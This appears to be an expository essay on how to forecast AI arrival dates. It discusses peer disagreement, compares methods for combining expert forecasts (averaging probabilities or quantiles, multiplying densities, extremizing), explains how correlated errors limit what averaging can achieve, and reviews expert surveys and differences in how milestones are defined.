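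A forecaster's general impression of AI can affect every input to his forecast, even if he hasn't seen the results. AI Futures Project reported that in April Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder needs, from 3 years to 1 year, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With the 4-month doubling time he was using then, that change makes the forecast date about 6 months earlier. The same impression could easily affect his guesses about coding uplift and revenue, and the dates based on all three inputs would then move together.

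The differences between the forecasters also suggest that the methods share an error. Kokotajlo's three methods gave nearly the same date, but his median was more than two years earlier than Lifland's using the same methods. Part of that gap comes from Lifland's adjustment for unknown mistakes, and the rest comes from inputs each man chose himself. If the choice of person changes the date more than the choice of method does, agreement among one person's methods is weak evidence. It would have been stronger evidence if a different person had chosen the inputs for each method without seeing the others' results.

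The November estimate that AI was speeding up AI progress 1.7-fold partly tested the forecasts. Lifland and his colleagues now all thought that a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, would probably arrive in 2027. In August, Lifland's median for the easier milestone had been January 2030. He and Halstead had moved their forecasts later to allow for unknown errors, but the first large error found implied earlier dates.

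This doesn't show that they were wrong to allow for unknown errors, or even to adjust toward later dates, because the milestones haven't arrived and the speed-up is itself an estimate. METR put the overall pace of progress at about twice the historical rate, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. At the bottom of that range, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2-fold, leaving little speed-up for the August model to explain. Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less than 50% likely and worries that some people are overreacting.

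Lifland and his co-authors responded to the surprise partly by keeping only the runs of the August model in which AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold by November. Half of those runs reach a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. But fewer than 4% of Kokotajlo's runs had a speed-up that large. If the actual speed-up happened for a reason the model leaves out, the surviving runs may have reached the right speed through the wrong mechanism, and their forecasts beyond November deserve less trust. The group also tried simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

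An explicit fallback could have helped here. Suppose a forecaster in August gave a 15% chance to the model being badly wrong, and thought a speed-up this large was 20% likely if it was badly wrong and 4% likely if it was right. If she accepts METR's estimate, the chance that the model is badly wrong rises to 47%, and she would rely much less on its dates, including the filtered ones. She could not have made this update with a fallback that only spreads arrival dates over the next century, because it gives no probability for a speed-up in November.

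## When disagreement among experts widens a forecast and when it narrows it

A forecaster who doubts her own model can look at what other informed people expect, but their expectations differ widely. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the research group Epoch AI, had a median forecast of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. In his essay for Forethought, Ord uses these two forecasts as examples of short and long timelines and argues that most people should adopt neither.

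### Ord's argument

Ord notes that well-informed people keep disagreeing. He doesn't think they are ignoring the evidence, since people in both camps have moved their forecasts earlier as AI improved. He argues that a forecaster has little reason to think she sees the question better than her peers do. To make a narrow forecast, she would have to think a peer was very unlikely to see it more clearly, "when that actually happens half the time". Many of her peers also work in other fields, and no one person is well placed to judge all their evidence and rules of thumb. Ord concludes that her forecast should be broad enough to cover their views.

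Ord adds that many experts hold broad forecasts. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra each forecast when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a lot, and Ord thinks a mixture of the three would be a reasonable forecast.

The argument holds even if the peers are not exactly equal. Suppose a forecaster's distribution is a bell curve centered on 2030 with a standard deviation of 5 years, and a colleague's has the same width but is centered on 2045. If she mixes the two with equal weights, her standard deviation rises to 9 years. If she gives her colleague only a 30% chance of having the better forecast, it is still 8.5 years, and at 10% it is 6.7. To stay near 5 years, she would have to be about 98% confident that her own forecast is the better one.

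These numbers depend on the assumptions that mixing is the right way to combine the two forecasts and that her colleague deserves substantial weight. Philosophers have argued about the second assumption.

### Who counts as a peer

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly (2010) describes the equal weight view, which holds that when peers disagree, each should give the other's opinion as much weight as her own. Under this view, if an agnostic gives a 50% chance to God's existence and an atheist gives 10%, both should move to 30%. If two forecasters apply this rule to their timelines one date at a time, each ends up with an equal mixture of the two forecasts.

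The philosopher Adam Elga defends the view with an argument about track records. Two friends who think themselves equally good judges watch a long series of horse races and sometimes disagree about which horse won. Suppose that whenever they disagree, one of them gives herself a 70% chance of being right. After enough races she will conclude that she is the better judge, which Elga considers absurd because her only evidence is that she kept siding with herself.

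He allows exceptions. In an example from David Christensen, who has defended a similar position, two friends divide the bill for a modest dinner. One calculates her share as $28 and the other as $280. The first can be fairly sure that her friend made a mistake, because even before doing the sum she would have expected anyone who gave such an answer to be wrong. A forecaster can dismiss a colleague's date on the same grounds only if she would have agreed beforehand that people who give such dates are usually mistaken.

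Kelly rejects the equal weight view because, if two people both misread the evidence, splitting the difference between their mistakes doesn't give either of them a reasonable belief. Kelly thinks a person should weigh the original evidence together with everyone's opinions about it, so someone who has read the evidence well can move less than halfway toward the other person's view. This is plausible as an account of rationality but hard to use, because a forecaster who has misread the evidence usually feels as sure of her reading as one who has read it well.

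Kelly's other objection applies more directly to timelines. He describes two people with the same evidence, one 70% confident of something and the other slightly less, who each think the other's confidence is also reasonable. He asks why either should move. A defender of equal weight has to answer that any body of evidence supports exactly one level of confidence. That is hard to believe of AI forecasts, where people have to weight several untested models by judgment. But Kelly's example involves a small difference. It could justify keeping a forecast of 2032 when a colleague says 2034, but it is a much weaker reason to keep a forecast of 2027 when a colleague says 2045.

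Weatherson points out that able philosophers dispute the equal weight view itself, so its defenders have to ask how much weight to give it. Ord doesn't need to settle this question, because a forecaster who moves only part of the way towards her peers still ends up with a much wider forecast.

It is less clear who the peers are. Kelly (2006) counts people as peers on a question if they are equals in general virtues such as intelligence and honesty, and in their exposure to the relevant evidence and arguments. Hardly any two AI forecasters meet that standard. An executive at an AI company sees models before their release, while an economist may know more about how slowly firms adopt new technology. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, the philosopher Matheson distinguishes idealized disagreements, between two peers who have shared all their evidence, from everyday ones, in which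 many people argue for years, share only some evidence and can't easily tell who is better placed to judge. The disagreement about AI timelines is an everyday one, though Matheson accepts the equal weight view for everyday disagreements too.

Elga argues that his view would not force people to suspend judgment about everything controversial, because two people who disagree about one controversial issue usually disagree about many related ones. Forecasters who differ on timelines, for example, often differ on whether AI can speed up its own development and on how much current methods leave out. If each sets aside all these disputed questions, she may have little left by which to judge the other's ability, and so no reason to count the other as a peer. This reply is too convenient for AI forecasters, since it would let each camp consult only its own members. Forecasters can also test each other's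 ability neutrally, using smaller predictions that can be checked sooner.

When evidence isn't shared, another person's forecast carries information that the forecaster doesn't have. That is a reason to move towards that forecast, but not necessarily to widen one's own. In one of Kelly's examples, two people read equally reliable thermometers, one showing 68 degrees and the other 72. Kelly takes it as obvious that neither person should stick with her own reading. If each thermometer has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the best estimate is 70 degrees with a standard deviation of 1.4, which is narrower than either reading justifies alone, even though the readings disagree.

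### Three ways to combine two forecasts

The same thing can happen with dates. Here are three ways to combine the bell curves centered on 2030 and 2045, each with a standard deviation of 5 years. (Such curves give some probability to dates already past, which a real forecast wouldn't, but they keep the arithmetic simple.)

Averaging the forecasts' probabilities gives a mixture, also called a linear pool. By the law of total variance, its variance is the sum of 25 from the spread within each forecast and 56.25 from the gap between them. The total is 81.25, so the standard deviation is about 9 years.

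Averaging the quantiles means taking the date halfway between the two 10th percentiles, the date halfway between the two medians, and so on for every percentile. With these forecasts, the result is another bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 years.

The last method is to multiply the two probability densities at each date and rescale the result to total 100%. This adds the precisions (the reciprocals of the variances), so the new variance is 1/(1/25 + 1/25), or 12.5, and the standard deviation is about 3.5 years.

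All three combined forecasts have their mean in the middle of 2037, but they would lead to very different plans.

| Method | Standard deviation | Chance of arrival before 2030 | Chance of arrival from 2035 to 2040 | Chance of arrival after 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 9.0 years | 25% | 14% | 25% |
| Average the quantiles | 5.0 years | 7% | 38% | 7% |
| Multiply the densities | 3.5 years | 2% | 52% | 2% |

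Each method of combining forecasts assumes a different reason for the experts' disagreement. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) explains that averaging probabilities treats the forecasts as rival accounts of the future, any of which could be right. Averaging quantiles treats them as noisy estimates of one correct distribution, so the differences between them are errors to cancel out. Multiplying the forecasts assumes that each expert has separate evidence and makes independent errors. It also assumes that the experts had no common starting point, because multiplying would count that more than once.

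Only averaging probabilities gives a wider forecast when the experts are further apart. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) proves that the width of a quantile average doesn't depend on the distance between the forecasts, and the same is true when one multiplies bell curves. If the later expert had said 2095 instead of 2045, both methods would have given the same widths as before, but centered on 2062, which both experts would have considered practically impossible.

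The size of the gap is therefore a useful check on the experts' stated uncertainty. If both experts had independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 years, the gap between their forecasts would have a standard deviation of 7.1 years, and a gap of 15 years or more would occur only about 3% of the time. Experts who are that far apart may have been unlucky, at least one may have been overconfident, or they may have had different milestones in mind, as Amodei and Erdil did. If a 15-year gap is typical for such experts, each expert's error has a standard deviation of about 10.6 years, and the error of their average forecast has one of about 7.5 years. A single gap can't support a precise estimate, but 7.5 years is much closer to the 9 years from the mixture than to the 3.5 years from multiplying.

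A forecast can be narrower despite disagreement among experts if they have separate evidence and differ no more than their stated uncertainty would suggest. If they differ by much more than that, the disagreement should widen the forecast.

### What happened when researchers tested the methods

In theory, averaging probabilities makes a forecast too wide if the experts are well calibrated. Howerton and her co-authors cite a proof that a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is itself calibrated only if the forecasts are identical. Each expert's distribution is already wide enough, and the differences between experts add more width. If the experts are overconfident, the extra width can correct for that.

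In *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler compare the two methods on economists' forecasts of US growth and inflation. They report that averaging quantiles did better, even where averaging probabilities produced an overconfident forecast.

Cooke found nearly the reverse. He analyzed 49 studies in which 530 experts gave percentiles for quantities in their own fields, including 580 whose true values were known. He used a statistical test to check whether the true values fell in each part of the forecast range about as often as they should have. Only about a quarter of the individual experts passed. The average of the experts' quantiles failed in 28 of the 49 studies, while the average of their probabilities failed in 2.

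Averages of probabilities are reliable but vague. They scored 0.49 on Cooke's measure of how informative a forecast is, compared with 1.03 for averages of quantiles. Weighting the experts by their accuracy did best overall. It failed in only 3 studies and scored 1.01 for informativeness, although Cooke tested it on the same questions used to set the weights.

In epidemic forecasting, the best way to combine models seems to depend on how far ahead the forecast looks. In a review, *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026) find that linear pools tend to be too wide for short-term forecasts. For longer-term projections of COVID-19, where individual models were more overconfident, the best method was a linear pool that left out the highest and lowest probabilities. In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub*, Howerton,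 Contamin and colleagues (2023) found that the 95% intervals of the median single model contained about 40% of actual case counts, whereas those of the pool contained 79%. The pool was still overconfident, even though the researchers had excluded the weeks after an unexpected variant took over.

AI timelines look more like the long-range COVID projections than like forecasts of next year's growth. The horizon is often long, and forecasters get little feedback on how wide their intervals should be. That favors averaging probabilities, as Ord suggests. But one of his two reasons for broad forecasts weakens the other. If the experts' own distributions are already broad enough, their disagreement adds less width than he implies. If the two experts in the example had each used a standard deviation of 15 years instead of 5, mixing their forecasts would have raised it only to 16.8. Mixing widens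 the forecast a lot only when the experts' own forecasts are narrow compared with the gaps between them.

### Combining separate pieces of evidence

Averages can also be too cautious. Suppose two people start by giving an event a 50% chance, and each then learns a different fact that raises their forecast to 70%. The average of their forecasts is 70%, but someone who knew both facts would forecast about 84%, because each fact multiplies the odds by 7/3 and the two together raise them to about 5.4 to 1.

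Forecasters can extremize an average probability by pushing it closer to 0% or 100%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* justifies this on two grounds. The first is that each person allows for her own ignorance, but a group knows more than any of its members. The second is that random errors near either end of the probability scale tend to pull an average towards 50%.

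Extremizing has worked well on questions about world politics. Satopää (2014) takes its success as a sign that the forecasters had different information, rather than just giving noisy versions of the same probability. Satopää and Ungar (2015) extend the idea to quantities such as dates. For example, two forecasters might both start with a mean of 2050 and a standard deviation of 10 years. Each then sees a separate, equally strong piece of evidence that points to 2030, and each moves to 2040 with a standard deviation of 7.1 years. Their average is 2040, but the best combined forecast, which uses both pieces of evidence, has a mean in late 2036 and a standard deviation of 5.8 years, so it is earlier and narrower than either forecaster's own.

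*Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016) notes that the adjustment should move a forecast away from the prior probability, not simply towards whichever of 0% or 100% is nearer. If experts give on average a 30% chance of some milestone by 2030, and the prior, before anyone looked at the evidence, was 10%, the adjustment should raise the 30%. Pushing the forecast towards 0% would lower it.

Someone also has to choose how much to extremize the combined forecast, and *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* cites this freedom as a reason for skepticism. Researchers can estimate the best amount from hundreds of resolved political questions, but AI forecasters can't do that for the arrival of human-level AI. Since many AI forecasters rely on the same benchmarks and few trend lines, the right amount is probably small.

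People who agree that evidence should add up still disagree about how to combine forecasts when they don't know which expert to trust. Suppose one expert gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 1%. A popular method takes the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 3.2%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the plain average, 5.5%, if there is no telling which expert is right. The plain average is safer for a planner worried about very early arrival, because one confident skeptic can't pull it close to zero.

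### Errors that averaging can't remove

Different people's forecasts can share an error, just as one person's methods can. If each forecast has an error variance of $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the error in the average of $n$ forecasts is

$$\sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right].$$

As $n$ grows, the second term shrinks towards zero while the first stays constant. The table shows the effect for 100 forecasters who each have a typical error of 10 years.

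| Correlation between errors | Typical error of the average | Typical spread among forecasters | Equivalent number of independent forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 year | 10.0 years | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 years | 9.5 years | 9 |
| 0.3 | 5.5 years | 8.4 years | 3 |
| 0.6 | 7.8 years | 6.3 years | 2 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 years | 3.2 years | 1 |

With even a correlation as modest as 0.3, 100 forecasters provide about as much information as three independent ones. Asking thousands more would hardly help, because the typical error of the average could never fall below 5.5 years. A researcher who ignored the correlation and divided the spread by the square root of 100 would report an error of 0.8 years, about a seventh of the true figure.

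AI forecasters can easily make the same mistakes because they extrapolate the same data series, read one another's reports and often know one another. Their forecasts also tend to move together. Ord reproduces a chart in which the average Metaculus forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. New evidence should change everyone's forecast, so this doesn't prove that they shared an error, but it suggests that most of their error was in the same direction.

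Following Ord's advice can make this worse. If the experts who said 2030 and 2045 each move halfway towards the other, both will say 2037. A third person who then asks for their opinions will find that they agree, although nobody has learned anything about AI. To avoid such "deference cascades", one commenter on Ord's essay usually gives probabilities close to their own unadjusted view. Forecasters who want others to combine their opinions should publish the forecast they held before deferring to anyone, even if they act on the adjusted one.

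### Why agreement is weak evidence

As the correlation in the table rises, the forecasters agree more closely but their average becomes less accurate. Someone who judged the uncertainty by the spread of opinion would therefore be most confident when the average was least reliable.

Economists have studied this problem because surveys record how much forecasters disagree, and disagreement is an easy stand-in for uncertainty. The relationship between them follows from an identity that Lahiri and Sheng derived. If the outcome is $A$, the forecasts are $F_1$ to $F_n$ and their average is $\bar F$, then

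$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(A - F_i)^2 = (A - \bar F)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(F_i - \bar F)^2.$$

The left side is the average squared error of the individual forecasters. The last term is their disagreement, which anyone can calculate once the forecasts are in. The squared error of the average, $(A - \bar F)^2$, is known only when the event happens.

For the forecasts of 2030 and 2045, disagreement is 7.5², or about 56, whenever the milestone arrives. If it arrives in 2040, the squared error of the average forecast is only about 6, so disagreement accounts for about nine-tenths of the forecasters' average squared error. If it arrives in 2060, the squared error of the average forecast is about 506, and disagreement accounts for only a tenth.

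When many forecasts are averaged, individual errors largely cancel, and the remaining error comes almost entirely from common shocks, which are events that move the outcome away from everybody's forecast. Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement*, conclude that total uncertainty equals disagreement plus the expected variance of these shocks. Disagreement is therefore a better measure of uncertainty in stable times and over short horizons. Over longer horizons, more shocks accumulate, but forecasters don't necessarily disagree more.

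Economists also disagree about which uncertainty to report with an average forecast. They usually report the size of the average's past errors. Lahiri, Peng and Sheng (2021) argue in *Measuring Uncertainty of a Combined Forecast and Some Tests for Forecaster Heterogeneity* that this understates the uncertainty a policymaker faces. They would report the uncertainty of a forecaster drawn at random, which adds disagreement to the common shocks. With a correlation of 0.3 in the table above, that means reporting 10 years instead of 5.5. Someone who acts on the average will make the smaller errors, so the wider measure seems too cautious when a long record shows how large those errors are. But it is a reasonable hedge for AI timelines, which have no such record, because nobody knows how large the common shocks will be.

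The identity implies that disagreement is more informative than agreement. If two forecasts are 15 years apart, at least one of them must be wrong by 7.5 years or more, whereas two matching forecasts could both be wrong by any amount. A wide spread of opinion is therefore a sound reason to doubt any single narrow forecast, but a narrow spread is only a weak reason to trust one.

AI forecasters disagree about some of the largest unknowns, such as whether growth will be superexponential, so the spread of their forecasts partly reflects that uncertainty. Other events would surprise nearly all of them, such as a war that cut off the supply of chips or a new method that nobody had thought of. If every forecaster gives such events too little weight, their forecasts can all be too narrow, and mixing them won't add the missing width.

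Economists estimate common shocks from forecasters' past errors. The Federal Reserve publishes figures on these errors with its projections, based on forecasts by several private and government groups. AI forecasters have far fewer resolved forecasts to work with, so anyone who widens a timeline to allow for common shocks has to rely largely on judgment to decide how much to add.

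## What AI experts disagree about, and by how much

Disagreement among experts is a reason to widen a forecast only if they disagree about the same event. Two people whose predicted dates for AGI are 20 years apart may expect different futures, or they may expect much the same future but use "AGI" to mean different stages of it.

### The newest survey

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel consists of several hundred computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers who regularly answer forecasting questions. In April and May 2026, its organizers asked when AGI would arrive. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and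 a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts about world politics, also gave an 80% chance, and their median date was 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree this century. For the overall probability to reach 50%, the conditional probability has to reach 50/80, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% at 2050 and the 75% at 2065, so the unconditional median is about 2057 or 2058. (This is approximate, since the expert with the median probability need not be the one with the median date.) The same calculation moves the 25th percentile from 2039 to about 2042. The 90th percentile, which is the upper end of the 80% interval, falls after 2100.

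Under the report's definition, AGI must be on the market and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. It must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, so falling short in a single occupation would delay the AGI date. A footnote in the same report instead describes the milestone as AI that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

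The panel itself decides whether AGI exists, so the organizers don't have to measure it, but the experts have to forecast one another's opinions as well as AI progress. An expert who expects a qualifying system in 2035, and thinks her colleagues will take five years to accept it, should answer 2040. The panel might also accept AGI too early by her standard, if most members use a looser one. In his Forethought essay, Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers can see the cloud clearly from below but can't say exactly when they have entered it. He mentions a February 2026 *Nature* article arguing that existing AI already counts as AGI. Ord would set the bar higher, but thinks the question is debatable. Some of the panel's uncertainty would therefore remain even if everyone knew exactly what AI would be able to do in each future year.

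Forecasts of a vote are also easy to misread. In the panel's first survey, experts estimated what share of the panel would describe progress by 2030 as "rapid", and the average answer was 23%. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert certain that 23% of her colleagues would choose "rapid" and the rest "moderate" would have given the same answer. The AGI question avoids this problem because experts give the probability of a majority.

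The experts gave their AGI dates half a year before the November evidence that led Lifland and his colleagues to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The experts may well have changed their dates since.

### How much of a date comes from the wording

The best evidence on the effect of question wording comes from an older survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) ran in autumn 2023 and reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked a random half of the researchers in how many years a milestone would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. They asked the other half how likely the milestone was by three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead.

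Researchers who had to name years gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 17 years. Those who had to name probabilities reached 50% only after 34 years. The researchers were randomly assigned a version of the question, so the two groups should have had similar beliefs about AI, and the form of the question must explain nearly all of the difference. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of AGI forecasting for the research organization RAND, puts the usual effect of such changes at 10 to 15 years.

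Combining both versions, Grace and colleagues got a 50% chance of this milestone by 2047. They asked another group when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and the 50% date was 2116. These are nearly the same event, because a machine that can do every task in an occupation can presumably do the occupation. So unless the researchers read the questions differently, the 69-year gap can't be a difference in what they expect to happen.

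Differences between the questions may have contributed to the gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, which may have made automation seem harder. Sarma and colleagues treat full automation as a later milestone that also requires economic deployment, but the question told respondents to consider only whether automation was feasible. Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents thought about adoption anyway, but they don't know what caused the gap.

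The wording of a survey question changes the center of the forecast a lot but explains little of its width. On a logarithmic scale, an equal mixture of two forecasts that differ by a factor of two has $(\ln 2 / 2)^2 = 0.12$ more variance than either alone. The combined 2023 forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, or 4 and 24 years ahead. If it were lognormal, its standard deviation on that scale would be about 1.4 and its variance about 2. The choice between asking for years and asking for probabilities would then account for about 6% of that variance.

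### Uncertainty within one forecast and differences between people

The law of total variance, applied earlier to a mixture of models, can also split the variance in a survey's forecasts into the average uncertainty within each expert's forecast and the spread between experts' central estimates. Across all the questions that let experts express uncertainty in the panel's first three surveys, Murphy and colleagues found that 49% of the variance was within experts' forecasts and 51% was between them.

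Those questions covered topics like self-driving taxis and drug discovery rather than AGI. If the same split holds for AGI dates, the panel's quartiles of 2039 and 2065 are too close together to represent the whole group. The panel's organizers usually report the median of the experts' own quartiles, which describes a typical expert's uncertainty but leaves out the differences between experts. Under that split, including those differences would double the variance and make the standard deviation of the combined forecast about 1.4 times as large.

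Researchers don't always notice how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much their views on the date differed from a typical AI researcher's, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot", although individual forecasts varied widely.

Comparing three forecasters gives a similar split. In 2023, Habryka hosted *AI Timelines*, a written conversation between Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil, who had each spent hundreds of hours on the subject. Their median forecasts for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs were 4, 13 and 40 years away, respectively. Their full distributions are available only as rough graphs, but we can suppose that each was lognormal with a log standard deviation of 1, which is somewhat narrower than Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026.

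| Forecast | Median wait | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 4 years | 1.1 to 14 years |
| Cotra | 13 years | 3.6 to 47 years |
| Erdil | 40 years | 11 to 144 years |
| Equal mixture of the three | 13 years | 2.1 to 76 years |

On the log scale, the variance within each forecast is 1 and the variance between their centers is 0.88, so 53% of the total variance comes from within the forecasts. The mixture has the same median as Cotra's forecast, but its longest plausible wait is about 36 times its shortest, compared with 13 times for each individual forecast. Someone who adopted Cotra's forecast because it was the middle one would have the right median but far too narrow a range.

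All three have since changed their forecasts. Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work moved from about 2063 to 2045. Cotra wrote in the comments on *AI Timelines* that her timelines had become substantially shorter, and close to those of a commenter who was about halfway between her 2023 view and Kokotajlo's. Halfway between her 13 years and Kokotajlo's 4 is about 7 on the geometric scale the commenter used. Kokotajlo's forecast moved later and then back to around the end of 2027, roughly where it started, though for somewhat different milestones.

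The gap between Kokotajlo's and Erdil's median forecasts has roughly halved since 2023, from 36 years to perhaps 18. But Erdil's median wait was ten times as long as Kokotajlo's in 2023, and if Erdil still expects 2045, the ratio is probably at least as large now.

### Have the estimates converged?

In an April 2026 review, Sarma and colleagues found that surveys, prediction platforms and models based on computing power had all moved towards earlier dates. They call this "directional convergence", but the dates in the review do not show that experts now agree more.

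| Method | Earlier median | Later median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus forecasters | About 2070 (in 2020) | About 2033 (in early 2026) |
| Models based on computing power | About 2050 (in 2020) | About 2030 (in 2025) |
| Surveys of AI researchers | 2060 (in 2022) | 2047 (in 2023) |

The earlier medians span 20 years and the later ones span 17, so the gap between the methods has barely narrowed in years and has grown much larger relative to the time remaining. Seen from 2020, the earlier dates were 30 to 50 years away, a ratio of 1.7 to 1. Seen from 2026, the later ones are 4 to 21 years away, a ratio of about 5 to 1. The comparison is rough because the methods date different milestones, and Metaculus uses one that is easier to reach, but it gives no sign that the spread has shrunk in proportion to the time remaining.

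The two survey questions from Grace and colleagues show the same pattern. The gap between the forecast dates for all tasks and all occupations fell from 104 years in the 2022 survey to 69 in 2023, but in both years the wait for all occupations was nearly four times as long as the wait for all tasks. Grace and colleagues also warn against taking the thinner band around the 2023 average forecast on their chart as a sign of agreement. The band shows how precisely they measured the average, and it is thinner than in 2022 because they surveyed more people.

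RAND's finding is compatible with the persisting spread, because estimates can move in the same direction and remain far apart. The people behind all three methods watched the same AI systems appear and could share an error, so the common direction is a weaker signal than Sarma and colleagues believe when they treat the methods as independent. It is a good reason to move a forecast earlier, but not to make it narrower in relative terms.

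### Disagreements that disappear on inspection

The review distinguishes three events that people call the arrival of AGI: the first system with the ability, its use in widely available products, and measurable effects on society. In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

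This matters when combining forecasts. In the previous section's example, mixing forecasts centered on 2030 and 2045 raised the standard deviation from 5 years to 9. If the second forecaster was predicting when AI would affect jobs, the mixture is a mistake. The forecast for the first capable system should stay at 2030 with a standard deviation of 5 years, and the effects on jobs need a separate forecast.

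Even one person's dates can depend heavily on how the milestone is defined. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* forecasts the gap between AI that can fill nine in ten knowledge-work jobs and AI that clearly outclasses the most brilliant people in nine fields out of ten. The essay gives a 25% chance that the gap is less than 1 year, 50% that it is less than 4 and 75% that it is less than 10. Someone who expects the first milestone in 2029 could reasonably give a median several years later for the second.

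Differences over definitions should widen a forecast only slightly, and only if the milestone is vague or depends on a vote, as in the panel's question.

Experts also disagree because they have seen different evidence. Sharing it would remove that disagreement and, as the previous section explained, can make the combined forecast narrower than any of the originals. Murphy and colleagues found that average forecasts were much the same among computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, even though staff at AI companies are the most likely to have private evidence about AI. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between the groups (7.8%) were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 5%.

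This is some evidence that private information explains little of the disagreement, although the groups were small and only about a quarter of the industry members worked at five leading AI companies. The heads of those companies do forecast much earlier dates than the panel. They may know more, but they also have an interest in sounding optimistic.

### Disagreement about how AI will develop

Sarma and colleagues conclude that people still disagree substantially even when they share definitions and information, and that people in the same organization often read the same data very differently. This is their judgment from a broad, unsystematic review that language models largely drafted under human direction, and they did not measure the disagreement. The 2023 conversation supports their conclusion, since its three participants were answering the same question and could ask each other for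 evidence.

Kokotajlo and Cotra both used a model in which the arrival date of AGI depends mainly on how much computing power is needed to train it and when companies will have that much. They disagreed about how much is needed, with Kokotajlo's central estimate a few orders of magnitude lower than Cotra's, partly because he thought that training on short tasks, plus a little on long ones, would be enough. Cotra also thought that the easy increases in chip spending would more likely than not run out before companies reached AGI, and that progress would then slow.

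Erdil doubted the model itself. He gave it a 50% chance of turning out to capture all or most of what mattered, and said that if he accepted it he would roughly agree with Cotra. On the lognormal assumption above, Cotra's forecast gives an 87% chance within 40 years. For Erdil's overall chance to be 50% by then, he must have given only about 13% if the model was wrong:

$$0.5 \times 0.87 + 0.5 \times 0.13 = 0.50.$$

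That fallback is very slow, with a median of over 120 years if it has the same relative width. Erdil chose it because he saw no other clear path to AGI. The weight on the model matters just as much. If he had given the model 80% weight and kept the same fallback, his median would have been about 18 years instead of 40. Cotra argued for a higher weight because the model covers many possible ways of turning computing power into ability and had already predicted well when AI would become interesting.

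People with different models can also draw different conclusions from the same news. By the time of Cotra's later comments, AI's performance on tasks lasting a few hours had improved almost twice as fast as she expected, but nobody had built the everyday assistants for shopping and booking that she had expected. She wrote that the right conclusion to draw from their absence depends on one's "underlying causal model". Many people thought that superintelligence by 2027 would require such assistants by 2024. Kokotajlo hardly believed this, and Cotra was in between. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a similar difference between Lifland and Erdil, who disagree about how strongly rising benchmark scores indicate progress towards human-level AI.

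This kind of disagreement should widen a forecast the most. More of the usual data won't settle it quickly, because each side can fit the data into its own account, and a forecaster who can't tell which account is right should give weight to several. She can still look for a test that would separate them. Kokotajlo and Erdil found one. Kokotajlo doesn't code, so he would need machine-learning engineers to run his experiments, and the two discussed when AI assistants could replace those engineers. Kokotajlo thought this would probably happen within 4 years, while Erdil thought it probably wouldn't within 15. They agreed that if it happened within 4 years, Erdil would move towards Kokotajlo's view, and that otherwise Kokotajlo would move towards Erdil's. The best public systems now have a time horizon of 27 hours, so Kokotajlo's prediction looks better.

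### How fast institutions adopt AI

People who agree about what AI will be able to do may still disagree about its effects. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers and superforecasters to forecast the US economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. They found that disagreement about the economy came mainly from different beliefs about the effects of highly capable AI, and much less from disagreement about how soon it would arrive. For growth in 2050, differences between scenarios accounted for less than 5% of the variance in the experts' forecasts.

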